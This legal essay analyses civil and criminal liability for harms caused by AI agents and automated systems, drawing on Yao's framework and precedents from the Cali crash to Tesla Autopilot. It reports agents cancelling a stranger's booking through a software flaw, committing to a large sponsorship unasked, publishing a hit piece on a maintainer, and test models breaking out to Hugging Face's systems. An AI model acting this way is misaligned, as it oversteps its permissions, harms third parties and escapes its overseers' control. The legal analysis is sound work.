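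Abbott would eventually judge people against computers. Suppose a child runs into the road 150 feet ahead of a car travelling at 40 miles an hour, and an automated car would have stopped in about 100 feet. Under that test, a human driver who hit the child would be liable, even if no reasonable human could have stopped in time. Courts would also compare computers with one another, so the standard would rise as the technology improved. For example, once most booking agents asked before altering another person's reservation, an agent that did not ask would fall below the standard.

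The idea suits driving because deaths per mile can be compared between humans and machines. Nobody counts how often human assistants harm strangers while booking gym classes, so a supplier would struggle to prove that its agent was safer. An average can also hide a change in the kind of harm. An agent might mix up fewer names than a person does but occasionally break into a computer system. Abbott's starting point is also weaker than it looks, because American courts already decide most design-defect claims under a standard close to negligence.

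### Yao's way of sorting harmful steps

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) offers the most detailed version of the conduct-based approach. It draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory that people act together when their plans fit, they respond to each other, and they both know what they are trying to do. AI agents imitate this well enough for users to relax, but they do not share the plan. Yao uses Bratman's theory to find where the agent's actions diverged from the user's plan, and takes the liability rules from existing tort law.

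| Type of interaction | What happens | Law that Yao would apply |
|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use | A person controls each step, as with a search engine | Product defects and warnings |
| Collaborative planning, agent acts | A person sets the goal and the agent chooses the means | The control test for contractors |
| Collaborative planning, person acts | The agent gives advice and a person follows it | Professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation |
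| Autonomous drift | The agent changes its aims without checking with the user | Frolic, which frees the user, and strict product liability for the developer |

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The case illustrates the advice category. The system's developer might share the blame if the system had presented the invented cases as real authorities it had retrieved, but the fault would lie mainly with the lawyers if the output had labelled the cases as unverified and included a warning to check a legal database.

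One incident can contain several types of interaction, so Yao would have courts classify the particular step that did the harm. They would put four questions to the interaction log, a timestamped record of instructions, actions and approvals:

1. Did a person set an overall objective?
2. Can the harmful step be traced back to that objective through the agent's recorded subgoals and tool calls, as a means of achieving it?
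3. Was the step within the agent's declared capabilities and the permissions it had?
4. Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation? A step crosses one if it is irreversible, affects a third party, has legal consequences or takes place outside the user's ordinary environment.

If the step was an unauthorised means to the user's goal, the control test applies. If nothing connects the step to that goal, or the agent was pursuing a new final aim, it is a case of drift. An agent that crossed a high-risk boundary should have asked first, but that does not determine which type of case it is.

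The gym incident happened after Yao wrote, but it fits easily into Yao's category of collaborative planning. Andrew set the objective, and removing someone ahead of him was an obvious way to move up. Nothing reported suggests that he gave the agent permission to alter other people's bookings. The step affected a third party, and the agent could not reverse it. On Yao's approach, the natural defendants are the people who built or supplied the agent, unless Andrew approved the method. He asked whether there was a way, but that is weak evidence of approval. According to Sharma, however, he worked for an AI company, so a court might expect him to have been more alert than most users to what an agent could do.

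### The Davos sponsorship

Yao's best example is a case the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent contacted people connected with the event, negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

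Yao treats this case as collaborative planning, because a sponsorship is a recognisable way to get into Davos. Heyneman chose the goal, while the agent chose the contacts, terms and price. A general request for access should not authorise a five-figure payment, so the developer, tool provider or deployer may be liable for letting the agent commit to one without a spending cap or confirmation step. Heyneman would share the fault if he had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to make contracts.

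The businessman thought he had a deal, and agency law protects people in his position through apparent authority, which binds a principal whose own conduct led the other side reasonably to believe that the agent could make the agreement. Ayres and Balkin would not let a principal escape a contract by claiming not to know what the AI was doing. They cite a Connecticut statute that allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no person reviewed it. Heyneman might therefore owe the 24,000 francs and have to recover the money from the developer. His loss would be purely financial, which makes a negligence claim difficult, and the developer's terms of service might limit what he could recover. Existing law may not produce Yao's allocation, even though it is fair to users like Heyneman.

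The other party gets less protection if it knows it should not rely on the system's offer. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes a customer who manipulated a car dealership's chatbot into offering a new Chevrolet for $1. The dealership did not have to honour the offer.

### The attack on a software maintainer

In February 2026, a software maintainer reported that an autonomous coding agent had published a personal "hit piece" after the maintainer's project rejected the agent's code. The agent's operator had reportedly told it to find bugs, propose fixes, respond to activity on the code-hosting site GitHub and write a blog. The operator gave it few other instructions and did not read the post before publication.

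Yao divides the incident into three steps. Handing over the work was collaborative planning. Writing the attack was closer to drift, because neither the operator's instructions nor any facts the operator had reviewed supported it. Publishing it was collaborative planning again, because the agent took a legally significant step on the operator's behalf without confirmation. The operator's liability would depend on how much freedom they had knowingly granted and whether they had ignored warning signs. A developer or deployer might still bear most of the liability if the system let the agent publish damaging claims without any review.

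The classification of the middle step is doubtful. An agent trying to get its code accepted might attack the maintainer to apply pressure, and the operator had told it both to respond and to blog. Under Yao's second question, the attack could then be a means to the operator's goal. The classification affects who is liable, because drift frees the operator and makes the developer strictly liable, whereas the control test leaves room to blame both.

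A court would have to base its decision on the subgoals the agent declared in its log. But Kolt notes that a model's recorded reasoning might not accurately reflect how it operates. Relying on an agent's stated reasons also comes close to searching for intentions, which Ayres and Balkin wanted to avoid.

### The Reasonable Agent standard

Yao turns the framework into a standard of care for developers, called the Reasonable Agent standard. It has four requirements:

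- **Confirmation gates:** before a high-risk action, the agent describes what it plans to do and waits for approval.
- **Disclosed uncertainty:** when people may rely on the agent's advice, it shows its sources and how confident it is.
- **Runtime checks:** during long tasks, the system regularly checks that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal, for instance by renewing permissions or using an outside evaluator.
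- **Logs:** whoever controls the records keeps a tamper-evident history of prompts, actions and approvals. If logs are missing, a court may draw conclusions against that party.

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can already ask for approval before running commands or using the network. These approval steps address technical risks, and Yao wants similar ones for large payments, harm to third parties and the publication of factual claims. A user who knowingly switches on an autonomous mode may bear more of the blame, but permission to send replies automatically would not cover inventing accusations against someone.

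Despite its name, the standard governs what developers build. A jury would check whether the agent had certain features, which is easier than imagining how a reasonable AI would behave. But an agent can have a feature that doesn't help. Yao concedes that users may become so used to confirmation requests that they stop reading them, and that uncertainty displays may overwhelm people.

The definition of a high-risk action also matters. For the invented booking company, it was worth paying someone to approve booking changes, but not every task. If every paid class counted as a financially material action, the standard could require approval for almost every task. Yao sensibly asks for checks in proportion to the risk, but a court would need something like the Hand formula to decide what is proportionate.

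### An agent with nothing to pay

Abbott accepts that computers own nothing and that the threat of liability would not influence them, so the manufacturer and others in the supply chain would pay damages. Abbott considers making owners pay instead but thinks this less suitable, because owners may often be the victims and manufacturers are best placed to make the product safer. Gabison and Xian point out a formal obstacle to applying agency law directly: an agency relationship needs both sides' agreement, which current AI agents cannot give.

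Making AI agents legal persons would not solve the problem of payment unless someone also gave them money or insurance. Shruti Rajagopalan, in an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), also objects that an AI agent may act without an identifiable human officeholder. Corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have all had legal personality, but they acted through officeholders whom the law could find, question and replace. Even when the people behind an AI agent are identifiable, there may be several. The gym agent was OpenClaw running on Anthropic's Claude, so "the developer" could mean either supplier.

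### Freeing users too easily

The contractor comparison gives users a reason to supervise their agents less. A business that gives its agent detailed rules and reviews its work looks like an employer and could be liable for whatever the agent does on the job, while one that just writes "fill every class" and never checks the work looks like a contractor's client. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Matthew Oliver's warning that this would create dangerous incentives for operators not to control their AI.

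Other rules reduce the problem by making the user's own care relevant again, including what they asked for and how much access they gave. California bars defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence, and Yao would assign part of the fault to users who grant sweeping powers. Principals can also be liable for negligent selection and supervision, and Gabison and Xian would match the care required to the risk. An agent that designs a public library and orders the materials needs closer supervision than one that books a holiday.

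Kolt would allocate liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. That would usually protect someone like Andrew, but not a large company that had the test results when it deployed an agent across thousands of customer accounts.

### A person as the measure

Judging software by the standard of a careful person can demand too little. Few human assistants could have found the flaw in the gym's booking system, so ordinary human care is a poor guide to supervising software that can. The Restatement partly addresses this by holding agents with special skills to a matching standard of care. Kolt worries that if this rule applied to AI, wealthy developers might avoid making specialised agents to escape the higher standard, leaving the work to companies that produce less safe ones.

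Comparison with a human assistant can also set the standard too high, because a human assistant may know a client's habits and tastes after years of working together. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish an agent designed as a proxy, which should copy its user's attitude to risk, from an off-the-shelf tool, whose developer sets or constrains that attitude. A daring investor might reasonably expect a proxy to gamble, but not an off-the-shelf tool. The distinction matters less when a stranger bears the loss, since the user's appetite for risk does not justify putting someone else at risk.

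Comparing the AI's conduct with a human assistant's helps a court most with limits that almost any adult would recognise, such as not breaking into a system or not spending $31,000 without asking. It helps much less with a technical choice that no human assistant has ever had to make.

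## When an incomplete objective could be a crime

A human assistant who found the flaw in the gym's software and used it to cancel a stranger's reservation could face prosecution. An AI agent can't be prosecuted, so a prosecutor in the fitness-class case would have to look at the people who built the agent or told it what to do. Andrew's guilt would depend on what he was thinking when he typed his request, and its wording would matter mainly as evidence of his thinking.

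### Why criminal law requires more than tort

Tort law moves a loss from one party to another, and an insurer often pays. A criminal conviction marks someone as a wrongdoer and can send them to prison. Prosecutors therefore have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and most serious offences require a guilty state of mind. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a man who had collected spent bomb casings from a government range and sold them for scrap. He said he had thought they were abandoned. That belief meant he might not have been guilty of theft, though it would not have protected him from a civil claim for the casings' value.

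Ordinary carelessness is rarely enough for a conviction. Under the Model Penal Code, if an offence doesn't name a mental state, the prosecutor must prove at least recklessness. A drafting slip that would cost the invented booking company $30,000 in damages would usually not be a crime.

Courts are also reluctant to punish omissions, as Krook (2026) points out in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*. An underspecified objective looks like an omission because the fault lies in an instruction that nobody wrote. A prosecutor can often avoid this problem by treating the launch of the agent as the criminal act, just as a motorist's failure to brake can be treated as part of the act of driving.

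### One request, four states of mind

Section 2.02 of the Model Penal Code defines the four mental states precisely enough to apply them to Andrew's request. He lives in Australia, where other statutes apply, so this is an exercise in American law. In each version below, he asks whether there is a way to move him up the waitlist, and only one fact about him changes.

Suppose he had read that the gym's software let anyone cancel anyone's booking, and he hoped the agent would exploit this. He would then have acted with purpose, because under the Code a person acts with purpose towards a result if it is their "conscious object", even if they don't think it likely. The fact that the agent did the work would not help him. Krook retells a sixteenth-century English case in which the intermediary was a person. A man called Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, she unknowingly passed it to their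 child, and Saunders was guilty of the child's murder. A conditional purpose usually counts too, so telling the agent to "hack it only if you have to" would be no defence.

Now suppose he had no such hope, but the agent replied that it could move him up by cancelling the first person's reservation, and he told it to go ahead. Even if he felt sorry for the stranger, he acted with knowledge, because he was practically certain that the stranger would lose the reservation. The confirmation steps that Yao recommends would therefore create a record of what the user knew, as well as prevent accidents. A user who approved the message without reading it would lack that knowledge, though he might still be reckless.

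In another version, the agent had cancelled a stranger's booking the month before, and Andrew noticed but asked again without adding a limit. This version fits recklessness naturally. The Code requires the risk to be "substantial and unjustifiable", and ignoring it must be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. Andrew has little justification, since he could have typed the limit in seconds, but a jury might hesitate to find a gross departure when only a gym class was at stake. The early bookings that Andrew actually saw are weaker evidence, because they showed that the agent could get round a limit but not that it would harm another customer.

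Finally, if the possibility never crossed his mind, he could be guilty only of criminal negligence, and only if missing a risk of that size was a gross failure. Researchers had written for years about agents exploiting security holes, but gym customers don't read that literature, so a conviction seems very unlikely.

Companies raise a problem that individual users do not. The booking company runs 200,000 tasks a year with a failure rate of 1 in 20,000. The chance that it gets through a year without a failure is

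(1 − 1/20,000)^200,000 ≈ e^(−10) ≈ 1 in 22,000

so its managers are practically certain that somebody will be hurt. If each failure were an intrusion, that might look like knowledge. Courts generally don't reason this way. A firm that digs many tunnels can predict that some workers will die, and prosecutors do not charge it with knowingly killing them. But the figures could still support a charge of recklessness, where the law allows one. Managers who saw them and refused to spend $40,000 on the written limit would have been aware of the risk and would have had a poor excuse for taking it.

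### Deaths in English law

In English law, a person can be guilty of gross negligence manslaughter without having noticed the danger. The offence requires a duty of care, a negligent breach that caused the death, and a serious and obvious risk of death that was reasonably foreseeable at the time of the breach. The breach must also be so bad that the jury considers it criminal. In *R v Adomako* (1994), the House of Lords upheld the conviction of an anaesthetist who failed for several minutes to notice that a patient's breathing tube had come loose.

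A hospital manager might tell an agent to shorten the surgical waiting list and give it power to edit the list. The agent removes patients who have not answered a text message, and one of them dies. A jury might well convict the manager if the manager knew that the agent could remove urgent cases but set no limits on it.

The result could be different if the manager had never tested the agent. In *R v Rose* (2017), an optometrist failed to look properly at the back of a boy's eye, where swelling would have revealed the condition that killed him five months later. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction because the risk of death had to be obvious from what she knew at the time, not from what a proper examination would have shown her. Likewise, in the waiting-list case, the results of a test nobody ran could not make the risk obvious. In tort, however, skipping a cheap test may itself be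 the breach that makes the hospital liable. Criminal law's more lenient approach is defensible, because ignorance is usually less blameworthy than indifference, but it gives a manager who fears prosecution a reason not to test the agent.

### Intrusions that nobody intended

Most harm from agents so far has involved computers rather than physical injury, and computer-crime statutes require a more culpable mental state than manslaughter does. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding authorized access. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) cites Justice Department guidance that prosecutors must be ready to prove the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized.

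California's Penal Code section 502 applies to a person who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer, or causes someone or something to access it. The words about causing access fit a person who works through an agent, but that person must still act knowingly. Andrew would meet the mental requirement of both statutes if he had hoped for the hack or approved it, but of neither if he had only taken the risk of a hack or never thought of that risk.

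Even if Andrew was willing for the agent to act as it did, he might have a defence to the federal charge. The agent was using Andrew's valid account, and the gym's software had no technical barrier. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed authorized access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but it left open whether a written policy is enough to put something off limits.

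The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI model entered the company's database, shows the gap at a larger scale. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards, in an environment whose only outside connection ran through a third party's software. The models found a flaw in that software and reached Hugging Face's systems two days later. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told senators that the published accounts "would read like a criminal indictment" if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". But no employee did these things or asked for them. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge under the current statute.

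Someone who shoots at one person and kills another is still a murderer, because criminal law transfers the guilty purpose from the intended victim to the actual one. That doctrine doesn't apply to OpenAI, which intended hacking only against practice targets with their owner's permission. Such hacking is lawful, so there was no guilty purpose to transfer to the actual target.

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), lawyers at Ballard Spahr, are more optimistic about a prosecution. In *AI Gone Rogue*, they point to section 1030(a)(5)(B) of the CFAA, which covers a person who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and thereby "recklessly causes damage". They argue that running a highly capable model with its safeguards off, set to exploit software flaws, could amount to recklessness. That plausibly describes the company's attitude to risk, but the recklessness in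 that section concerns the damage, and the access must still be intentional.

The cited precedents do not resolve the question of intent, because both defendants intended the access and misjudged what would follow, whereas OpenAI's staff apparently intended no access to Hugging Face at all. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program spread across the early internet and crashed machines. He had not meant to harm them, but he had written the program to enter other people's computers. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a civil case, a court allowed a claim that a remote software update had damaged the owner's car. Porsche had meant to send the update.

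Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI governance, offered Johnson a different argument. Only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it didn't know what its agents might do, so by the third or fourth, a repeat would be "knowing". That goes too far, because awareness that models sometimes break out is only awareness of a risk, while knowledge requires practical certainty of the result, or at least awareness of a high probability that the relevant facts exist. Repeated incidents do make recklessness much easier to prove, but the present statutes don't cover recklessness about access.

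President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, tells the attorney general to "prioritize the enforcement" of the CFAA against people who use AI to break into computers illegally. Cohen and colleagues treat this as a new source of legal risk for AI companies. The order may lead to more investigations, but it cannot remove an element of an offence.

### Uber, Tesla and Boeing

Prosecutors have brought charges after automated systems killed people while following designs that omitted something important. None of the three best-known American cases led to a conviction for the design.

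On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk, in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software labelled her a vehicle, then a bicycle, then something else, and with each change it discarded the tracking history it needed to predict her path. It never classed her as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The Board also criticised Uber's assessment of safety risks and its supervision of test drivers.

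In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. The following year a grand jury indicted the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide. Investigators had concluded that she was looking at her phone. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and received three years of supervised probation.

This is close to a textbook case of an underspecified objective. The engineers wanted a car that avoided people, but the one they built didn't account for jaywalkers. Someone on the engineering side could easily have foreseen jaywalking. But prosecutors would have had to find an individual engineer or manager who had noticed the omission or been grossly negligent in missing it, while the case against Vasquez rested on her own conduct in the driver's seat. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in Vasquez's position a "moral crumple zone"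 because they absorb the blame for a system over which they had limited control.

The driver in *People v. Riad* is easier to blame than Andrew, because he could have read about the limits of the system he relied on. Kevin Aziz Riad was using Tesla's Autopilot in Gardena, California, in December 2019 when his car left a freeway, ran a red light at 74 miles an hour and hit a Honda Civic, killing two people. Autopilot at that time kept a car in its lane and at its set speed but did not stop for traffic lights, which is plainly part of driving. Los Angeles County prosecutors charged Riad with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. Evidence at a preliminary hearing indicated that nobody had touched the brakes for six minutes before the crash. He pleaded no contest and in June 2023 received two years' probation. Tesla was not charged.

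In the Boeing case, the company itself was the defendant. Flight software on its 737 MAX pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. The original version relied on one sensor at a time, so a faulty reading could make it force an aircraft that was flying normally towards the ground. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, rather than with an offence based on the design itself. It alleged that two of Boeing's technical pilots had misled the Federal Aviation Administration about when the software could operate.

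Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, in return for a deferred prosecution. The government later found that Boeing had broken the agreement. A judge rejected a guilty plea, then dismissed the charge in November 2025 at the government's request. A jury had already acquitted the one pilot whom prosecutors charged. The case suggests that an AI developer faces more criminal risk from hiding what an objective leaves out than from the omission itself.

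### When no human is guilty

Krook describes a case in which a user tells an AI agent to "make me lots of money". The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, hires people through freelance websites to register a company and run meetings, and has the scheme working within weeks. The user is horrified. On Krook's analysis, the user and the developer lack intent, the agent is not a legal person, and the freelancers are guilty only if they knew what they were part of.

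Krook then counts the outcomes for four actors in each of five scenarios. Of the twenty outcomes, one carries clear liability, ten depend on what the person knew or how careless they were, and nine carry no liability. This count makes the gap look wider than it is, because five of those nine are for the AI agent itself. The pyramid scheme also runs for weeks, so a user who watched money arrive without asking where it came from might become reckless partway through, even if the original request was innocent. The gap is real for a single fast act, such as an intrusion that ends before anyone looks.

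One response is to accept the gap and prosecute the humans who were reckless. This keeps punishment for people who deserve it, and it needs little new law for deaths and injuries. Its main weakness is evidence. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document every decision to reduce safeguards, because a recorded risk analysis can answer a charge of recklessness. The record helps a company that analysed a risk and acted sensibly, but if the company went ahead despite the danger, prosecutors can use the same record to prove that it knew.

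### Extending corporate liability

A company can be guilty of a federal crime if an employee commits it within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, a rule the Supreme Court approved in 1909. Ohm's substitution of "employee" for "agent" shows where this rule fails. If software replaces the employee, the company gets the same work done, but there is no guilty mind to attribute to the company. In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), the law professor Mihailis Diamantis argues that companies should answer for algorithms they control and profit from much as they answer for staff.

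The objection is that a company could then be guilty of a crime even after taking every sensible precaution. American law already allows this when a rogue employee commits the crime, so the unfairness would not be new, but prosecutors would have far more opportunities to bring such cases if AI agents outnumbered employees.

English law offers a model that gives more weight to care. Since September 2025, a large organisation has been guilty of an offence if an employee or other associate commits fraud for its benefit, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent this. A person must still have committed the fraud, but a legislature could extend the offence to acts by software that would be fraud if a person did them. The company would then have to show that its instructions and controls were reasonable. For deaths, the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 already allows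 an organisation to be convicted without anyone identifying a guilty individual. Conviction depends on whether senior management's way of organising the work was a substantial part of a gross breach of duty. The hospital in the waiting-list example could be convicted under the Act even if the manager was not.

### Punishing the AI

In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Abbott and the legal philosopher Alex Sarch take seriously the most radical option, convicting the AI itself. They use the term "hard AI crime" for harm that would be criminal if a person caused it but that prosecutors cannot trace to any culpable human. They suggest that a conviction could publicly condemn the wrong done to the victim. It could also deter developers and owners, who would lose a valuable system if a court ordered its destruction. One objection is that software has no mind to be guilty. They reply that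 the law already convicts corporations, which have no minds either, by attributing mental states to them.

The comparison with corporations is of limited help. A fine on a company falls on shareholders and managers, who can change how it behaves. Destroying a model also punishes its owner, whom a fine would reach more directly. Krook adds that if a court punished one running copy of an agent, its user could open a new window and start again, while punishing the whole model would shut down many other copies that were not involved in the offence. Convicting the software could also make the humans behind it look like bystanders.

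Abbott and Sarch decided against punishing AI. They thought it would require troubling changes, such as giving AI some form of legal personality, and that more modest reforms could address most of the problem. They preferred wider civil liability together with new offences for negligent design, testing or operation of AI, and possibly a designated person responsible for each system.

### An offence of unsafe release or operation

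Such an offence would punish creating the danger, so a prosecutor would not need to prove that anyone intended the intrusion or the death. Krook wants strict criminal liability for users where a risk is common knowledge, and for developers where the harm is public or systemic. Some politicians have proposed narrower or harsher versions. The GUARD Act would punish companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in April 2026, according to Senator Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). The Act keeps a mental element, as *Blumenthal and Murphy Cosponsor Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots*, from Senator Blumenthal's office, describes crimes for companies that "knowingly make available" such chatbots. At the other extreme, *Bernie Sanders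 proposes 20 year prison sentence for AI devs*, from Tom's Hardware, reports a proposal to imprison developers who press ahead with superintelligence.

American courts have convicted managers without proof of intent. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse, because he had the authority to fix the problem. He was fined $250. In *United States v. Hanousek* (1999), a railroad supervisor received six months in prison after a worker's digger ruptured an oil pipeline beside a river. An appeals court held that ordinary negligence was enough under the Clean Water Act. A similar offence for leaving an AI agent unconstrained would be conceivable, but people should be able to tell in advance what conduct is criminal. Everyone on a building site knows what protecting a pipe involves, while engineers still disagree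 about what reliably restrains an agent.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

The bill from Senators Hawley and Murphy would create an offence of roughly this kind. A Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, sets out its main provisions, which would amend the CFAA and carry both criminal and civil liability:

- **Operators** would be liable if they knew that their agent would "recklessly" cause damage or loss through hacking.
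- **Developers** would be liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place and knew, or should have known, that the agent was capable of it.
- **Enforcement** would lie with the US attorney general and state attorneys general, who could pursue attempts and conspiracies as well as completed hacks.

The operator provision is awkward because software cannot be reckless in the legal sense. If an operator must know that the hacking will happen, the provision adds little for incomplete objectives, because their writers seldom know this. According to Roll Call, Hawley described the aim as liability for reckless deployment. On that reading, the Andrew who had watched his agent hack a booking the month before could be guilty if the stranger's loss counted, but the Andrew who never thought about hacking would still not be guilty.

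The developer provision reaches much further. Hawley spoke of reckless design, but "should have known" is the language of negligence, and 葉's account mentions no requirement that the negligence be gross. After the incidents of summer 2026, no leading developer could plausibly deny knowing that its agents can hack. A trial would therefore depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable, the same question a jury would decide in a tort case, but a conviction could bring a prison sentence. In a news release carried by Targeted News Service, Murphy promised that developers would "Prioritize Safety or Face Prison Time". Training that rewarded agents for exploiting security flaws, with no penalty for leaving the test environment, would be strong evidence against the developer. The provision would fit the rest of criminal law better if its criminal part were limited to gross negligence and ordinary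 negligence were left to the civil part.

Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote on 1 October that the senators had introduced the bill, while Hawley's release that day, also carried by Targeted News Service, said that they had announced it. Like the AI LEAD Act, it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Even if it passed, prosecutors could not charge anyone with the new offences for the intrusions of 2026, because the Constitution bans retroactive criminal laws.

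## How courts have judged incomplete instructions to machines

When automated vehicles have killed people, prosecutors have mostly charged the person at the controls. Civil courts have sometimes also examined the instructions the machine was following. Supporters of a negligence standard think a jury can tell a careful objective from a careless one, while those who would replace that standard doubt it. Some evidence comes from six disputes since 1995, which concern a flight computer, a driver-assistance system, a trading program, a chatbot, a benefits system and a self-driving car. None involved a modern AI agent, but in each a machine caused a loss while following incomplete rules.

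### One letter in a flight computer

On the night of 20 December 1995, American Airlines flight 965 was descending towards Cali, Colombia, along a narrow mountain valley. The controller offered the crew a straight-in landing, which was quicker than the route in their flight plan. They accepted in a four-second exchange and then had to reprogram the approach in a hurry.

One of the pilots wanted the aircraft to head for Rozo, a radio beacon near the runway. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit in *Piamba Cortes v. American Airlines, Inc.* (1999), he typed the letter R into the flight management computer, which can steer the aircraft along a route the crew enters. The screen showed twelve waypoints, starting with Romeo, about 132 miles to the northeast. The pilot selected Romeo without checking, and the aircraft turned left towards the mountains, still descending.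 The crew noticed the turn and tried to get back to the valley, but the aircraft hit a mountain on the way. The crash killed 159 people, and four survived.

The computer did what the pilot told it, but the single letter R was not enough to identify the beacon he meant. The crew's charts had led them to expect that R meant Rozo, while the database matched it to a different beacon. The *Cali Accident Report* (1996) by Aeronautica Civil, the Colombian aviation authority, explains that the computer would bring up some waypoints from their first letter but others only if the pilot spelled out the name. Pilots learned how to operate the computer, but not much about this underlying logic.

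The captain's earlier instruction to fly directly to the Cali beacon had also caused trouble, because the computer deleted every waypoint in between from the display, including the one where the new approach began. Boeing had by then developed a software change that kept those waypoints visible, but nobody had installed it on this aircraft. In a design-defect case, a claimant could point to that change as the safer alternative.

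In the first of the litigation's two stages, the passengers' families sued the airline. A treaty, the Warsaw Convention, limited compensation to $75,000 per passenger unless the airline was guilty of "willful misconduct". Judge Stanley Marcus of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida held, without a trial, that it was (*In Re Air Crash Near Cali, Colombia on December 20, 1995*, 1997). The families had complained of four main errors, including failing to verify the waypoint before entering it, but Marcus put most weight on another, the decision to keep descending at night when the aircraft was far off course. He also held the airline liable to the families of six cabin crew members under Florida's ordinary negligence law. American had already admitted at least two breaches of the standard of care.

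The appeals court overturned the ruling on the passengers' claims in 1999. A revised version of the treaty now required proof that the airline had acted "recklessly and with knowledge that damage would probably result". The judges took this to depend on what the pilots had actually realised, which a jury would have to decide. Their ruling is therefore closer to the criminal law of recklessness than to the tort of negligence, and it does not establish how carefully a reasonable pilot must enter an instruction.

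In the second stage, American tried to make two suppliers cover part of what it had paid. Honeywell had supplied the flight computer, and Jeppesen its navigation database and the matching charts. A claim by one wrongdoer for others to share the cost is called contribution. The suppliers argued that the pilots' misconduct barred the claim, but the court refused to end the case on that basis in *In Re Air Crash Near Cali, Colombia on December 20* (1998).

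CBS News' *Jury: Crash Mostly Airline's Fault* reported that, after a nine-week trial, a jury found American 75 percent responsible, Jeppesen 17 percent and Honeywell 8 percent. The jury also found that the two suppliers had produced a defective product. American and its insurers had already paid victims and families $300 million. The suppliers' combined 25 percent share would be $75 million, but the court still had to hold hearings on what they owed. FlightGlobal reported American's most serious allegation, that the suppliers had knowingly left the database defect uncorrected for years.

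The verdict is a helpful precedent for AI in the everyday sense of the word, though it binds no other court. A user gave a short, ambiguous instruction, someone else had designed how the machine would interpret it, and jurors were able to divide the blame between them. But juries don't give reasons, so nobody can tell whether the 17 percent was for the naming scheme, the failure to warn pilots about it, or both. The pilots were also professionals whose training materials told them to verify their position constantly, so the 75 percent is a poor guide to how much blame an ordinary user such as Andrew should bear.

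The crash also bears on Yao's proposal that agents should ask for confirmation before risky actions. The pilot had to choose from a list of twelve waypoints before the aircraft turned, which was a confirmation step of sorts. The airline's procedures also required each pilot to get the other's spoken approval before changing the flight path through the computer. Neither safeguard worked for a crew that was short of time.

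### Autopilot at a junction

The driver in *Benavides v. Tesla* had also stopped monitoring his car. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. His Model S went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. She died and he was severely injured.

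Autopilot's task was to keep the car in its lane and at a set speed. Tesla intended Autopilot's steering function for highways without cross traffic, but the software let drivers turn it on elsewhere. The claimants argued that Tesla should have restricted where Autopilot worked and done more to check that drivers were paying attention. They also argued that Tesla's marketing had led drivers to trust the system too much. Tesla blamed the driver, McGee, who had overridden the car's speed control by pressing the accelerator.

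The judge dismissed the claims of manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation before trial, leaving defective design and failure to warn. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible for the crash and McGee 67 percent. It valued the two victims' losses at $129 million. Tesla's share was $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

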